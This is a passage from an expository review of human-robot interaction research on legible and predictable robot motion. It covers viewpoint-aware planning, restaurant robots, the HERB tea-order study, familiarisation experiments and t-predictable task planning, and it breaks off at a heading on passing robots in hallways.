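In some scenes, legible motion helps little, however much exaggeration is allowed. Dragan notes that it has little advantage over predictable motion when many objects stand close together. A robot can still use the legibility score to find the pickup order that leaves the fewest ambiguous reaches. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot explicitly yield or ask for clarification when its motion cannot resolve an ambiguity.

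### The view from where the person stands

A path can stay well within its cap on exaggeration and still fail to convey the robot's goal because of where the person is standing. A swing to the right that is obvious from across the table can be barely visible to someone standing beside the robot.

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) changes the cost function to account for this. Its planner calculates the cost of a path as it appears in the flat image the observer sees, and the rest of the method stays the same. For an observer at the side of the table, the more distant bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates upwards instead of to the right.

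The researchers tested this with 22-second videos of a dot seen from the side and collected 196 responses. The videos paused after 6, 12 and 18 seconds, and each time people guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The path designed for the side view scored significantly higher than the path designed without a viewpoint (p = 0.04). Both paths had the same duration and the same trajectory cost in the room, so only the direction of the exaggeration could explain the difference.

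By the third pause on the new path, the dot had begun to descend towards its goal, and several people thought it was changing goals because they had taken its upward movement as a sign that it was heading for the far bottle. Every exaggerated path eventually has to return to its target, and the return can undo some of the detour's benefit. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the hand could stop directly above the object and then descend vertically.

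The model also covers observers who lose sight of the hand behind something. It estimates where the hand might be from the point where it disappeared and the time that has passed. Changing the hidden part of a path can't affect what the observer sees, so the planner exaggerates only the visible parts. In one test, a grey area with a small window in it covered part of the scene, and the planner sent the dot past the window. Among 94 people, this path scored significantly higher than one that ignored the grey area and missed the window.

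When a simulated seven-joint arm followed the original kind of legible path, people guessed its goal correctly 20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 44 per cent for the viewpoint-based path, based on 278 responses from two camera angles. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the studies with the dot, random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so the original path would have misled people and the better one would still not have beaten chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that arm motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

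### Restaurant robots and seated customers

A robot that carries food between tables faces the same difficulty with many observers, who turn their heads and cannot always see it. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a planner for this setting that plans only a short way ahead and keeps recalculating. It first works out the robot's ordinary path to each customer. It then looks for a path whose direction of travel resembles that of the ordinary path to the correct customer and differs from those of the paths to the others. The planner gives no weight to movement outside the customer's field of view, which it assumes to be 120 degrees wide, and adds a penalty when the robot leaves that field.

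To test the planner, the researchers showed 132 people videos of a simulated restaurant from a customer's position. Each person saw a robot using either the new planner or an ordinary one. The videos showed the first 75 per cent of the robot's route in three segments. After each segment, people said that the robot was coming to them, that it was going to someone else, or that they weren't sure. Answers after the first segment counted most towards the legibility score. The 95 per cent range for the average score was 0.75 to 0.85 with the new planner and 0.5 to 0.6 with the ordinary one.

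The advantage came from the first two segments. The difference in the third was not significant, perhaps because the robot's target was fairly clear by then on either path. The researchers had decided that a highly legible planner should score between 0.8 and 1, and they acknowledge that theirs only partly reached that range. They also ran the system in their laboratory on Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, but did not measure how people interpreted its movement there.

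Amirian and colleagues report that their robot sometimes zigzags to avoid resembling the paths to other customers, which is an unwanted side effect. Their planner doesn't cap the cost of a path. It adds the legibility terms to the ordinary costs using weights that the programmer sets, and the researchers describe choosing these weights as an open problem. In the trust region, λ plays a similar role but adjusts automatically to keep the path's cost under the cap.

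A path designed for one customer may also suit the others less well. Amirian and colleagues note that in earlier work on restaurant robots, the person the robot had planned its path for guessed better, but other people sometimes guessed worse.

### Closer to an obstacle than people expect

A legible path can pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, as in the earlier example, even when the cost function penalises closeness. Capping the total cost at β does not prevent this, because the total combines the effort of the movement with the obstacle penalty. A path could pass close to the obstacle and still stay below β if it were efficient elsewhere. In her thesis, Dragan therefore adds a separate obstacle penalty when planning legible motion in a cluttered scene. This separates what the robot must avoid from what the observer expects it to avoid, although a penalty still allows some trade-off,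 which a fixed minimum distance would not.

The problem is more serious if the obstacle is a person. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* warns that close, rapid approaches can make people startle involuntarily. A person who flinches from a robot's arm benefits little from knowing sooner which bottle the robot is reaching for.

### Adjusting the amount of exaggeration

Exaggeration is also wasted when the goal is already obvious. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* describes a system that checks beforehand whether exaggeration is needed. It draws an ellipse from the robot's current position to a little beyond the target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the system produces a legible path. Otherwise, it produces an efficient one.

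In simulated reaches where the two blocks were far apart, the system scored 0.80 for efficiency, compared with 0.31 for a method that always exaggerated. When the blocks were close together, the system kept less distance from the wrong block than the other method did but took a much shorter path. The overall score is based on distance from the wrong block when the blocks are close and on efficiency when they are far apart, which are the same priorities the system was built to follow. The system also ran on a real arm, taking about 5 seconds to compute a path, but the researchers left studies with people for future work.

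*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* replaces this choice between two styles with a continuous setting, from −1 for deliberately ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible. The researchers generated many curved paths to each goal and ranked them by a legibility score. They trained one diffusion model to produce a path for a given setting and another to turn that path into robot movements. At the most legible setting in a two-dimensional task, the average separation from the wrong block was 1.96 for one of the targets, compared with 1.97 for a method that always exaggerates and 1.54 for a diffusion model with no legibility control.

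The score behind the dial treats each goal as the centre of a bell curve and compares how well the hand's position fits each one. With curves of equal width, the log-odds again grow in proportion to the distance from the wrong goal, so this score has no peak either. The training data keeps the paths within bounds, because the researchers limited how far the example curves could bend and a setting of 1 means the most legible of those examples.

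Their choice of curves therefore limits exaggeration, as a trust region does, but they set that limit without a test like the one that singled out a cap of 40. The exaggeration setting has been tried only in simulation, so nobody yet knows which level people would find clearest, or whether the highest would make them doubt that the robot was reaching for anything.

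## Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), eighteen people filled tea orders alongside HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier experiments. HERB fetched a coloured cup, and the person gathered the ingredients for it from bins of the same colour. Once both had put their items on a tray, they moved on to the next order. People who recognised early which cup HERB was reaching for could start gathering ingredients sooner, whereas participants in the video experiments could only stop the video.

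### Why only the third order tests the difference

Each round had four orders and four cups, two at the front of the table and two at the back. People knew that HERB would take the front pair before the back pair, so they had to work out which cup it would take only on the first and third orders. On the second and fourth, only one cup in the pair was left.

The front cups stood far enough apart for a straight reach to reveal the goal early. The back cups were farther from the robot and closer together, so a straight reach for one looked at first much like a straight reach for the other. The third order was the main test because it used the back cups, and because each person had by then watched HERB fill two orders and was less likely to be startled by it.

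Each participant did a practice round and then three rounds, one each with functional, predictable and legible motion. The researchers varied the order of the three types across participants. They called the types "programs" so that participants wouldn't look specifically for differences in movement. HERB did not react to what the participant did, and every reach took the same amount of time.

The predictable and legible reaches came from the planners described earlier. The functional reaches came from a rapidly exploring random tree, a common method that tries random arm positions and connects those it can reach without a collision until they form a path from the start to the goal. The researchers shortened this path, but the arm still twisted and turned, and it could seem to be heading for the wrong cup until near the end.

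### Coordination time and the main results

The main measure was coordination time, the time from the start of the robot's motion until the person inferred its goal. The researchers asked people to say which cup was the robot's goal, and stopped timing when they named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients, whichever came first. This measure avoids a problem with the video experiments, which gave every wrong guess a score of zero. Here, a wrong guess only adds the time the person takes to correct it.

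Total task time also starts with the robot's motion, but ends when the last ingredient touches the tray.

| Measure | Predictable compared with functional | Legible compared with predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination time | Shorter (p < .0001) | 33 per cent shorter (p = .01) |
| Total task time | Shorter (p < .0001) | Slightly shorter, not significant (p = .27) |
| Choice of best program | Higher, not quite significant (p = .08) | Higher (p < .01) |
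| Rating scales | Higher on every scale | Mostly a little higher, not significant |

Seventeen of the 18 people identified the cup sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. In the first order, where the cups stood well apart, coordination time did not differ between the two kinds of motion. The observer model predicts this, since a straight reach is already legible when no other cup is a plausible target. The lack of a difference also makes it less likely that people reacted faster merely because a wide movement caught their attention.

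Much of the time saved disappeared before the ingredients reached the tray. Video recordings showed that some people inferred the right cup early and began gathering ingredients, but then hesitated and looked back at the robot because they weren't confident enough to stop watching it.

The p-value of .27 probably understates the evidence for a saving in total time. Dragan and colleagues say they used a repeated-measures analysis, which should compare each person with themselves. But the figures they report match an analysis that treats the 54 test trials as coming from 54 different people. Differences between quick and slow people then count as noise and can hide a small, consistent effect. Fifteen of the 18 people had a shorter total time with legible motion. If the two motions did not differ in their effect on total time, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of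 the time. Legible motion therefore seems to have saved most people a little time, though the study gives no good estimate of how much.

Even if people had clearly saved time, the orders would not have been finished sooner, because HERB took longer to do its part than people took to do theirs. Anyone who finished early had to wait for the cup. Total task time in this study is therefore the time people needed for their own share of the work.

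Functional motion caused more obvious problems. Most people kept working beside the erratic arm, though the researchers had expected them to wait until it stopped moving. They complained more about being unable to coordinate with it than about safety. One woman called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. Others saw intentions in motion that a random search had produced, writing that the robot was searching before it chose a cup, that it was "playing on purpose", or that it had "tricked" them. One person preferred this program to the other two, and a couple of people rated it the most intelligent.

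### Choices and ratings

At the end, participants chose which program they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion. All participants had also rated each program on several scales, such as fluency, trust and safety, but these ratings did not separate legible from predictable motion. The largest gap was in fluency, and there was no gap in safety.

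People's choices may have shown a difference that their ratings did not for two reasons. Choosing forced them to compare the programs directly, whereas they could give two similar programs the same high rating. The ratings were also already near the top of the scale. When asked whether it was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for, people gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and legible motion 6.61. Both kinds of motion must have seemed easy to work with after a round with the functional arm.

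The choice questions are also limited because they record only people's first choices. Predictable motion fell just short of a significant advantage over functional motion on these questions, even though people rated it much higher on nearly every scale.

### Why people said they had expected the legible motion

The questionnaire also asked about predictability directly, for instance whether the reach "matched what I would have expected given the cup it was reaching for". People tended to rate the legible reach higher than the straight one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In their comments, some called the legible reach "natural", "direct" or "efficient", and some called the straight reach "inefficient". One comment wrongly described the straight reach as first going towards the other cup.

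Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. On their account, people found the legible motion easier to work with and concluded that they would have expected it all along. As evidence, they report a correlation of .91 between ratings of predictability and legibility.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers all three kinds of motion and functional motion scored badly on both scales. In a made-up example, suppose functional motion averages 2 on each scale and the other two motions average 6. Individual answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the two ratings are unrelated within each kind of motion. The correlation would still be about .91, or about .78 with a standard deviation of 1. A high correlation could therefore arise even if people never confused the two properties. The comments are better evidence of rationalisation,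 since some of them describe the robot's path incorrectly.

To test their explanation, the researchers removed the need to infer a goal. Their follow-up appears to be the online study in which 16 people first saw one example of HERB's predictable motion, then chose the predictable reach about 70 per cent of the time. The reported p-value would fit 22 choices out of 32, which would be two choices per person.

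This follow-up supports rationalisation only if nothing else explains the change. Dragan uses the same result to argue that seeing one example of HERB's motion changes what people expect. Both arguments must also be consistent with the 432-person experiment, in which people who shared no task with the robot rated HERB's curved reach at least as close to their expectations as the straight one. So people can sincerely expect this robot to reach in a curve without rationalising.

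Dragan answers that people in the tea study had already seen predictable motion in the practice round. Both they and the 16 people online had therefore seen an example, and only those in the tea study needed to coordinate. That is a reasonable reply, but the groups also differed in other ways. The people online formed an expectation and then chose between two videos, while those in the tea study worked beside a real arm for a whole round and then filled in a rating scale. A stronger test would show everyone the same reaches, give only half the people a task that depends on the goal, and ask both halves the same question.

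Predictability concerns what people expect before the robot moves, so a questionnaire rating given afterwards depends on their memory of an expectation they may never have formed. The task also involves predicting which cup comes next, so people can easily take "predictable" to mean that the cup was easy to guess. The researchers saw this risk and rephrased their questions, but the ratings may still partly reflect how easy the cup was to guess.

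It is safer to have people give their prediction before they see the robot move. In the 432-person experiment, they drew the path they imagined. In another of Dragan's studies, they described the motion they expected and then tried to pick it out from three videos. Their accuracy correlated at .73 with their ratings of the robot's actual motion, so ratings can work fairly well when people are only watching. But after a shared task, a high predictability rating may mostly reflect how easy the robot was to work with.

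### Weak points in the design

For each functional reach, the researchers generated a small set of random paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score. This shows how badly motion can turn out when a planner ignores observers, but it makes functional motion look worse than it is on average. The choice does not affect the comparison between predictable and legible motion, except that participants may have rated both higher in contrast to the functional motion.

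The practice round probably put legible motion at a disadvantage, because it gave everyone extra experience with predictable reaches. That makes the shorter coordination time with legible motion more convincing, and the ratings of expectedness more surprising.

HERB also took the cups in the same order in all three test rounds. One man noticed and, in his last round, named the cup almost immediately even though the motion was functional. Others may have partly remembered the order without mentioning it. Varying the sequence of programs spreads that advantage across the three motions, but with 18 people, a few who remembered the cup order could still affect the results.

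Sample size is the larger limitation. Each person did one test trial per kind of motion, always with the same arrangement of cups, so the 33 per cent reduction applies to one scene that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. The study also found that extroverts were less likely to prefer legible motion (r = −.49, p = .04), but with so many measures and so few people, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

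### Later studies with shared tasks

In later studies, legible robot motion has not reliably reduced the time people take to coordinate with the robot. In *Me and You Together* (Faria, Silva and colleagues, 2017), a Baxter robot poured water for 33 people in groups of three. Each person had to work out whom the robot was about to serve, then either hold out their cup or move it away. People recognised that the robot was coming to them after a median of 2.63 seconds with predictable motion and 3.00 seconds with legible motion, not a significant difference.

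The other results favoured legible motion more. People whom the robot was not serving realised this after 2.66 seconds with predictable motion and 1.59 seconds with legible motion. The paper gives a p-value of 0.77 for this comparison, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.08, which is suggestive but not significant. Six of the 33 predictable movements confused people about whom the robot was serving, compared with one of the 33 legible ones. Predictability ratings did not differ between the motions, so here too people did not rate legible motion as less predictable.

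Faria and colleagues got the best results from a robot that chose between the two styles. It swung wide when the other cups stood on one side only and the arm could come in from the empty side. It moved directly when cups surrounded the target or blocked a wide approach. People took 1.70 seconds to recognise that this robot was coming to them, significantly less than with either style alone, and nobody mistook its target. In earlier trials, wide movements had confused people when cups stood less than 50 centimetres apart. In the tea study, legible motion helped because the cups were close together, but HERB had only two cups to distinguish and free space to one side. A wide reach among three people can pass close to someone else's cup. The researchers also taught Baxter its legible movements by guiding the arm by hand, so their study tests wide movements in general more than the planner that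 HERB used.

In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018), 18 people and a robot each emptied a cup into one of two bins. The robot chose the bin, and the person had to use the same one. People moved towards the right bin sooner when the robot's motion was legible, but the difference fell just short of significance. They did rate legible motion higher for fluency and for the robot's contribution and capability. The tea study had found a clear gain in time but none in the ratings.

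Part of the reason may be that many people in the pouring task were not trying to be fast. Chang and colleagues noticed them timing their pour to match the robot's. Coordination time ran until a person started moving their cup towards a bin, so it included any time they spent waiting for the robot after they knew the right bin. HERB's partners could end the timing by speaking, so they could reveal an inference before acting on it.

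Legible motion helps little when a person's work hardly depends on the robot's goal. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023), 40 first-time users screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table. They didn't need to know which block the arm had taken until the end, when they replaced it. Over 12 rounds, legibility had no significant effect on comfort, but sharing more of the workspace with the arm made people clearly less comfortable. In the early rounds, people paused more when the legible motion was slow than when it was fast. The researchers suspect that the slow motion confused people, who stopped to work out what the robot was doing. The legible motion in this study also differed in design from HERB's, because the arm first lined up with the block's column on a grid.

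How early people get information may matter more than the shape of the robot's path. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) used virtual-reality handovers to vary when people could see the angle at which they would have to pick up a peg. People performed better when they could see the angle earlier. This supports the basic reason for legible motion, that people act better on information they get sooner, but it doesn't show that a swing of the arm is the best way to provide that information.

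A robot can also learn to move legibly without a model of what observers think. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, a humanoid robot reached for a coloured button, and a person pressed a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident which one it would be. The robot learned by trial and error. Its reward depended only on how quickly and correctly the pair completed the task, and included no measure of legibility. Across experiments with 30 people, its movements became more legible, and movements it had learned with one person were also easier for others to read. Because people acted as soon as they felt confident, finishing quickly depended heavily on guessing quickly, which would not be true of a task like the one with the nuts and bolts.

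Real tables also hold more than two cups. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched Baxter robots reach for objects and guessed the target, but had no other task. Two legible planners did about equally well among five objects. Among 20, a planner that steered the hand around the other objects was significantly easier to read than an established planner that kept the hand high and then brought it down onto the target. A planner that does well with a few objects may therefore not be the best choice for a crowded table.

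Four orders also gave people little time to get used to the robot. Dragan expects that people who work with a robot for longer will adapt to how it moves and need legible motion less. She doubts the need will disappear, because people still exaggerate their movements when they work together, even though they know very well how other people move.

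## Making a robot's behaviour easy to foresee

Legible motion helps people who do not know what a robot is going to do, but many people who work near robots already know. A warehouse worker who sees a robot moving a full cart towards the loading docks can guess its destination, but still needs to foresee its path to keep out of the way. An exaggerated swing to one side would reveal nothing new about the destination and would make the path harder to foresee.

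Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* reports on focus groups with 24 Amazon workers, half of whom had experience with a robot that moves carts through the same aisles as people. The workers wanted such robots to "behave predictably" when passing, for instance by continuing in a straight line. They also wanted a simple signal, such as blinkers, when a robot's intent was ambiguous. The samples were small, and most of the five studies the paper draws on had other purposes. But the participants may share an aisle with robots for years, and most hardly depended on what the robots were carrying. Their situation is common, and it differs from that of someone filling tea orders with HERB.

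Unexpected robot behaviour can be dangerous. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points to a history of serious accidents with automated systems, which often happened because operators were wrong about what the machine would do next. People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a surprise. When one of the Amazon robots stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a participant concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, although nothing in its motion showed that it could detect one.

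A planner that chooses the most efficient path produces predictable motion only if observers share its measure of efficiency, and people disagreed about what was efficient for HERB. Researchers have tried to reduce this mismatch by teaching people how the robot moves and by teaching the robot what people expect. In longer tasks, a robot can also choose its first actions so that people can guess the rest.

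### Teaching people how the robot moves

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa showed 25 people online how the robot HERB reaches for a bottle in 13 positions on a table, spaced 15 cm apart. They ordered the examples from simple to complex and told people to try to learn how the robot moves. Before and after this training, everyone took the same six-scene test. For each scene, they imagined and described the reach, then watched three videos and chose the one that matched what they had expected, or none of them. The three motions always differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or the elbow, enough to matter to someone standing nearby.

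Accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent. It was highest, at 84 per cent, for bottle positions included in the training. It did not improve for two positions at the edge of the table that were left out of the training. People still felt confident that they could predict HERB's motion, rating themselves 5.76 out of 7 on average. They may also have learned what to look for by taking the test beforehand, so people might learn less from ordinary exposure to a robot.

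The researchers then changed the cost function so that HERB moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, which is the opposite of how people reach. Before training, 24 new participants picked out this motion from three videos 34 per cent of the time, which is about chance. After training, they picked it out 48 per cent of the time. In scenes where HERB's original motion was one of the alternatives, people chose it more often (48 per cent) than the motion they had just studied (43 per cent).

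Seeing more examples did not improve accuracy, which was no higher with 21 examples than with 13, and was lower with 29. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people who saw many examples stopped remembering individual reaches and formed a less accurate general rule, though they add that the drop could be due to chance. Seeing a few dozen examples seems to weaken people's initial expectation, which may come from how human arms move, but not replace it.

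The training method may be partly responsible. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023), a workshop paper, describes this kind of training as repetition and argues that people also need contrast, meaning examples of what the robot would not do. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants saw only correct examples during training and never found out which of their test answers were right.

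People can put themselves in danger when they predict a robot's motion better but still imperfectly. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After watching examples of its motion, they stood about 19 cm closer. Eight were then within reach of the moving arm, up from three before, as the reported test statistic implies. The increase was just short of statistical significance. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much. The training may instead have taught the wrong thing, since a person can recognise the right motion in a video without knowing how far out the elbow will come.

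### Teaching the robot what people expect

The obvious way to teach a robot is to guide its arm through the motion. A program can then search for a cost function that explains the demonstration, but this takes too much computation for an arm with many joints, and beginners find it hard to guide an arm well. Dragan tried a simpler method that keeps the demonstrated path and learns how to stretch it to a new start and end. With up to six expert demonstrations of a pointing gesture, the robot HERB reproduced three further demonstrations more closely than with a standard method. This shows that the robot can copy a demonstrator, but not that onlookers would have expected those movements.

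In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) propose learning the observer model from people's guesses about the robot's goal, which are easier to collect than demonstrations. Researchers who evaluate legible motion already show people a path and ask which object the robot is reaching for. If seven out of ten people answer "the red cube", the model should give the red cube a probability of 70 per cent.

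A small neural network takes the position of the hand relative to one object and returns a number, V, for how strongly that position suggests the object. Adding up V over the whole path gives the object's score, s, and the scores of all the objects give the probabilities:

s(G) = ∫ V(position of the hand relative to G) dt

P(G | ξ) = exp(s(G)) ÷ [sum of exp(s) over all objects]

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities are as close as possible to the share of people's guesses that each object received. Because the network scores one object at a time, the same model can handle a table with four objects or eight. But the score does not depend on the order in which the hand passes through the positions, even though early cues are the most useful to someone waiting.

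Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 paths in simulation and trained the network to imitate four existing formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score. It imitated them with at least 87 per cent accuracy, even in new scenes, so it is flexible enough to replace them. However, the researchers have not yet trained it on people's guesses, and a network that imitates the formulas also inherits their errors. When the same researchers compared ten such formulas with people's judgements, they found only moderate agreement.

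The network needed about 10,000 paths to reach 80 per cent accuracy. At ten guesses per path, people would have to give 100,000 answers, which Wallkötter and colleagues accept is too many. They suggest choosing the paths more cleverly. They also suggest keeping a hand-written formula and learning only some of its values, mainly so that engineers can still prove that the robot is safe. This would probably require fewer answers too.

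A robot could also learn from how people move when they want others to understand them. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. The experimenter worked on a laptop during half of the reaches and watched the rest, when people had to make their target clear through movement alone. When watched, they took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and their hand was fully open after 59 per cent of the movement instead of 71. Many also changed their grip, for example taking the farther bottle from above. Few visibly exaggerated the path of the hand, apart from two pilot participants who already knew about the research on legible motion.

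The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and showed 30 people videos of every combination. The score was the fraction of the video a person watched before guessing correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggeration | 0.629 |
| Slower movement | 0.504 |
| Changed grip | 0.515 |
| Slower movement and changed grip | 0.460 |
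| All four cues, including earlier hand opening | 0.444 |

Exaggeration on its own made people's guesses worse. Everyone watched on a flat screen from across the table, and the arm always swung sideways, so a planner that took the viewpoint into account might have done better. The researchers also shaped the paths by hand, based on one participant's movements, without using a legibility score.

The benefit of slower movement is also uncertain because a longer video can lower the score without helping anyone recognise the target sooner. Someone who needs one second to recognise it scores 0.5 on a two-second video but 0.4 on a video lasting two and a half seconds. The changed grip does not have this problem, and it had the largest effect in the researchers' overall analysis.

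How much a curved path helps also depends on the robot. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of generating motion in a series of experiments with people, and found that the best one depended partly on the arm's design and on how success was measured. Kebüde and colleagues summarise this work as showing that simple or straight motions can express intent as well as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot is. If a robot's straight motions do express intent as well, it can take the expected path without surprising people who know its goal, and with little loss to those who don't.

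### Choosing first steps that reveal the rest

In a task with several steps, a person can know the goal and still not know what the robot will do next. Someone cooking with a robot may know that it will chop all the vegetables, but not in which order.

Planning researchers have defined predictability for such tasks in several ways. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) scores a whole plan from 0 to 1, based on the labels people would attach to the robot's actions. Each action has one label for the current task and another for the next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a higher score when the person sees fewer possible ways to finish the task after the robot's first few steps. But simply counting these possibilities gives a sensible way of finishing the same weight as a very roundabout one.

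Fisac and colleagues weight the possibilities by their cost. They call a plan t-predictable if a person who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. The score is the probability of a correct inference:

P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions) = exp(−C(remaining actions)) ÷ [sum of exp(−C) over every way of finishing from there]

This is the same rule that gave each path of the robot's hand a probability, applied to sequences of actions. As before, C includes a multiplier for how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Fisac and colleagues set this multiplier to 1 in their experiments.

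A made-up example shows how the score changes the robot's choice. A robot starts at (−1, 0) and has to visit shelf A at (0, 0), shelf B at (−4, 3) and shelf C at (4, 3). It may finish at any shelf, and the cost is the length of the route.

| Route | Length | Probability before the robot moves | Probability once it has reached the first shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 14.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 14.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
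| B, A, C | 14.2 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| C, A, B | 15.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B, C, A | 17.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 18.8 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Shelf A is the nearest, and both of the shortest routes begin there. But B and C are equally far from A, so a person who sees the robot at A has to guess which comes next. If the robot goes to B first, A is clearly the sensible next stop. This route is only 2 per cent longer, and the person can foresee the rest of it with 95 per cent probability.

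The planner uses both of the inferences that people make about actions. The robot chooses its early actions to inform observers, as in legible motion, and its later actions match what an efficient robot would do, as in predictable motion. If t is zero, the score is the predictability of the whole plan. In legible motion, the robot's goal is already settled, so what it must convey is fixed, but in the example the planner chooses both the first shelf and the order that this shelf reveals.

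The example also shows a weakness in the formula. Going to C first scores the same as going to B first, although starting with C makes the route 13 per cent longer than the shortest one. The formula leaves out the cost of the first t actions, so a planner that relies on it alone may begin in a way that makes no sense to the person watching.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method online with layouts of five or six targets. They analysed the answers of 200 people, who watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. The robots used planners with t set to 0, 1 or 2. The model's probabilities correlated at .87 with how often people were right. People predicted best when t matched the number of targets they had seen the robot visit, although after two targets the planner with t = 2 was not significantly better than the one with t = 1. The researchers had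 picked layouts where the method promised the largest gains, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an average layout.

After seeing two targets, people did not prefer the robot with t = 2 to the one with t = 1. Some found the t = 2 robot easy to predict, while others called it "misleading" or complained about its odd starting points, as might be expected without the cost term. Fisac and colleagues expect a weighted combination of several values of t to work best in practice.

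They then had 14 people work with a real robot that drove to five targets on the floor. Each person steered a small toy robot by phone and had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot did, so they needed to work out early what order it would visit them in. People succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot used the planner with t = 1 than when it took the shortest route (p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the planner. Some of the four layouts were ones where people online had predicted the shortest route better, so this was a fairer test than the online one. It is also better evidence than ratings given after a shared task, because people had to act on their predictions.

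The idea also applies to a single movement. A t-predictable robot choosing between two passages would take the narrower one, because a narrow passage leaves less doubt about the path the robot will follow.

### Observers who see or know less than the robot

Everyone in these experiments could see the whole scene. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) covers cases where a person may see only part of it. The planner estimates what the person believes from what they have seen so far, and can choose a route on which they will see more of the robot. The programmer decides what the planner is rewarded for.

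To make the robot predictable, the planner assumes that at every step the person guesses the most probable next action. The penalty for an action is the probability that this guess is wrong. If two actions tie for most probable, the penalty is one half for taking either and one for taking any other. Scoring each step separately suits tasks in which chance events can disrupt a long plan.

Another reward discourages behaviour that looks random. It adds random behaviour to the explanations the person might consider, then penalises the robot as that explanation becomes more probable. The added explanation resembles the "something else" hypothesis that Dragan and Srinivasa described but left out of their planner. Lepers and colleagues tested their planner on benchmark problems with a simulated observer that only watches, not with people.

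A person may also see everything the robot does but have the wrong map. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a robot that searches a building for survivors while a commander follows its position on a screen. The commander's map shows the rooms but not the obstacles. The robot therefore uses the commander's map to judge how clearly a route shows its goal, and its own map to judge how difficult the route is. In their example, the robot drives over some obstacles to avoid heading towards rooms that are not its goal.

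One method uses an ordinary planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. For each plan, it calculates after every step how efficient the robot's actions so far would be for each possible goal. If the lowest-cost plan for a goal costs 10 and the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions costs 12.5, the efficiency for that goal is 10 ÷ 12.5, or 0.8. A formula converts these efficiencies into a probability for each goal. The program then scores each plan by how clear it makes the true goal, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest score.

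The penalty matters a great deal. These are the results for two of the nine kinds of task they tested, delivering packages and stacking blocks, compared with the cheapest plan:

| Weight of the penalty | Packages: legibility | Packages: length | Blocks: legibility | Blocks: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 2.44 times | 6.24 times |
| 0.01 | 1.43 times | 1.17 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
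| 0.1 | 1.06 times | 1.01 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

Without a penalty, the robot can keep raising its score by repeating actions in a loop, much as a hand could keep raising the original legibility score by swinging farther out. No people took part in these tests either, and Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to test whether their efficiency measure matches how people judge a robot's plans.

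## Passing a robot in a hallway

A person who meets a robot head-on in a hallway can usually tell which end it is heading for. They still have to decide whether to step left or right, and that depends on which side the robot is about to take. If the person and the robot move to the same side and then both correct, they can end up shuffling back and forth in front of each other, as two people sometimes do.

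In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) use the term "intent representation" for the choice of what a robot's motion should reveal. In a restaurant, it makes sense for the motion to reveal the robot's destination. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022) showed 300 people videos of robot waiters from a customer's seat and asked how likely it was that the robot was coming to their table. A seated customer wants to know this and is not in the robot's way, but a pedestrian in a hallway is in the way and gains little from learning where the robot will be in a minute.

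### Passing as a rotation

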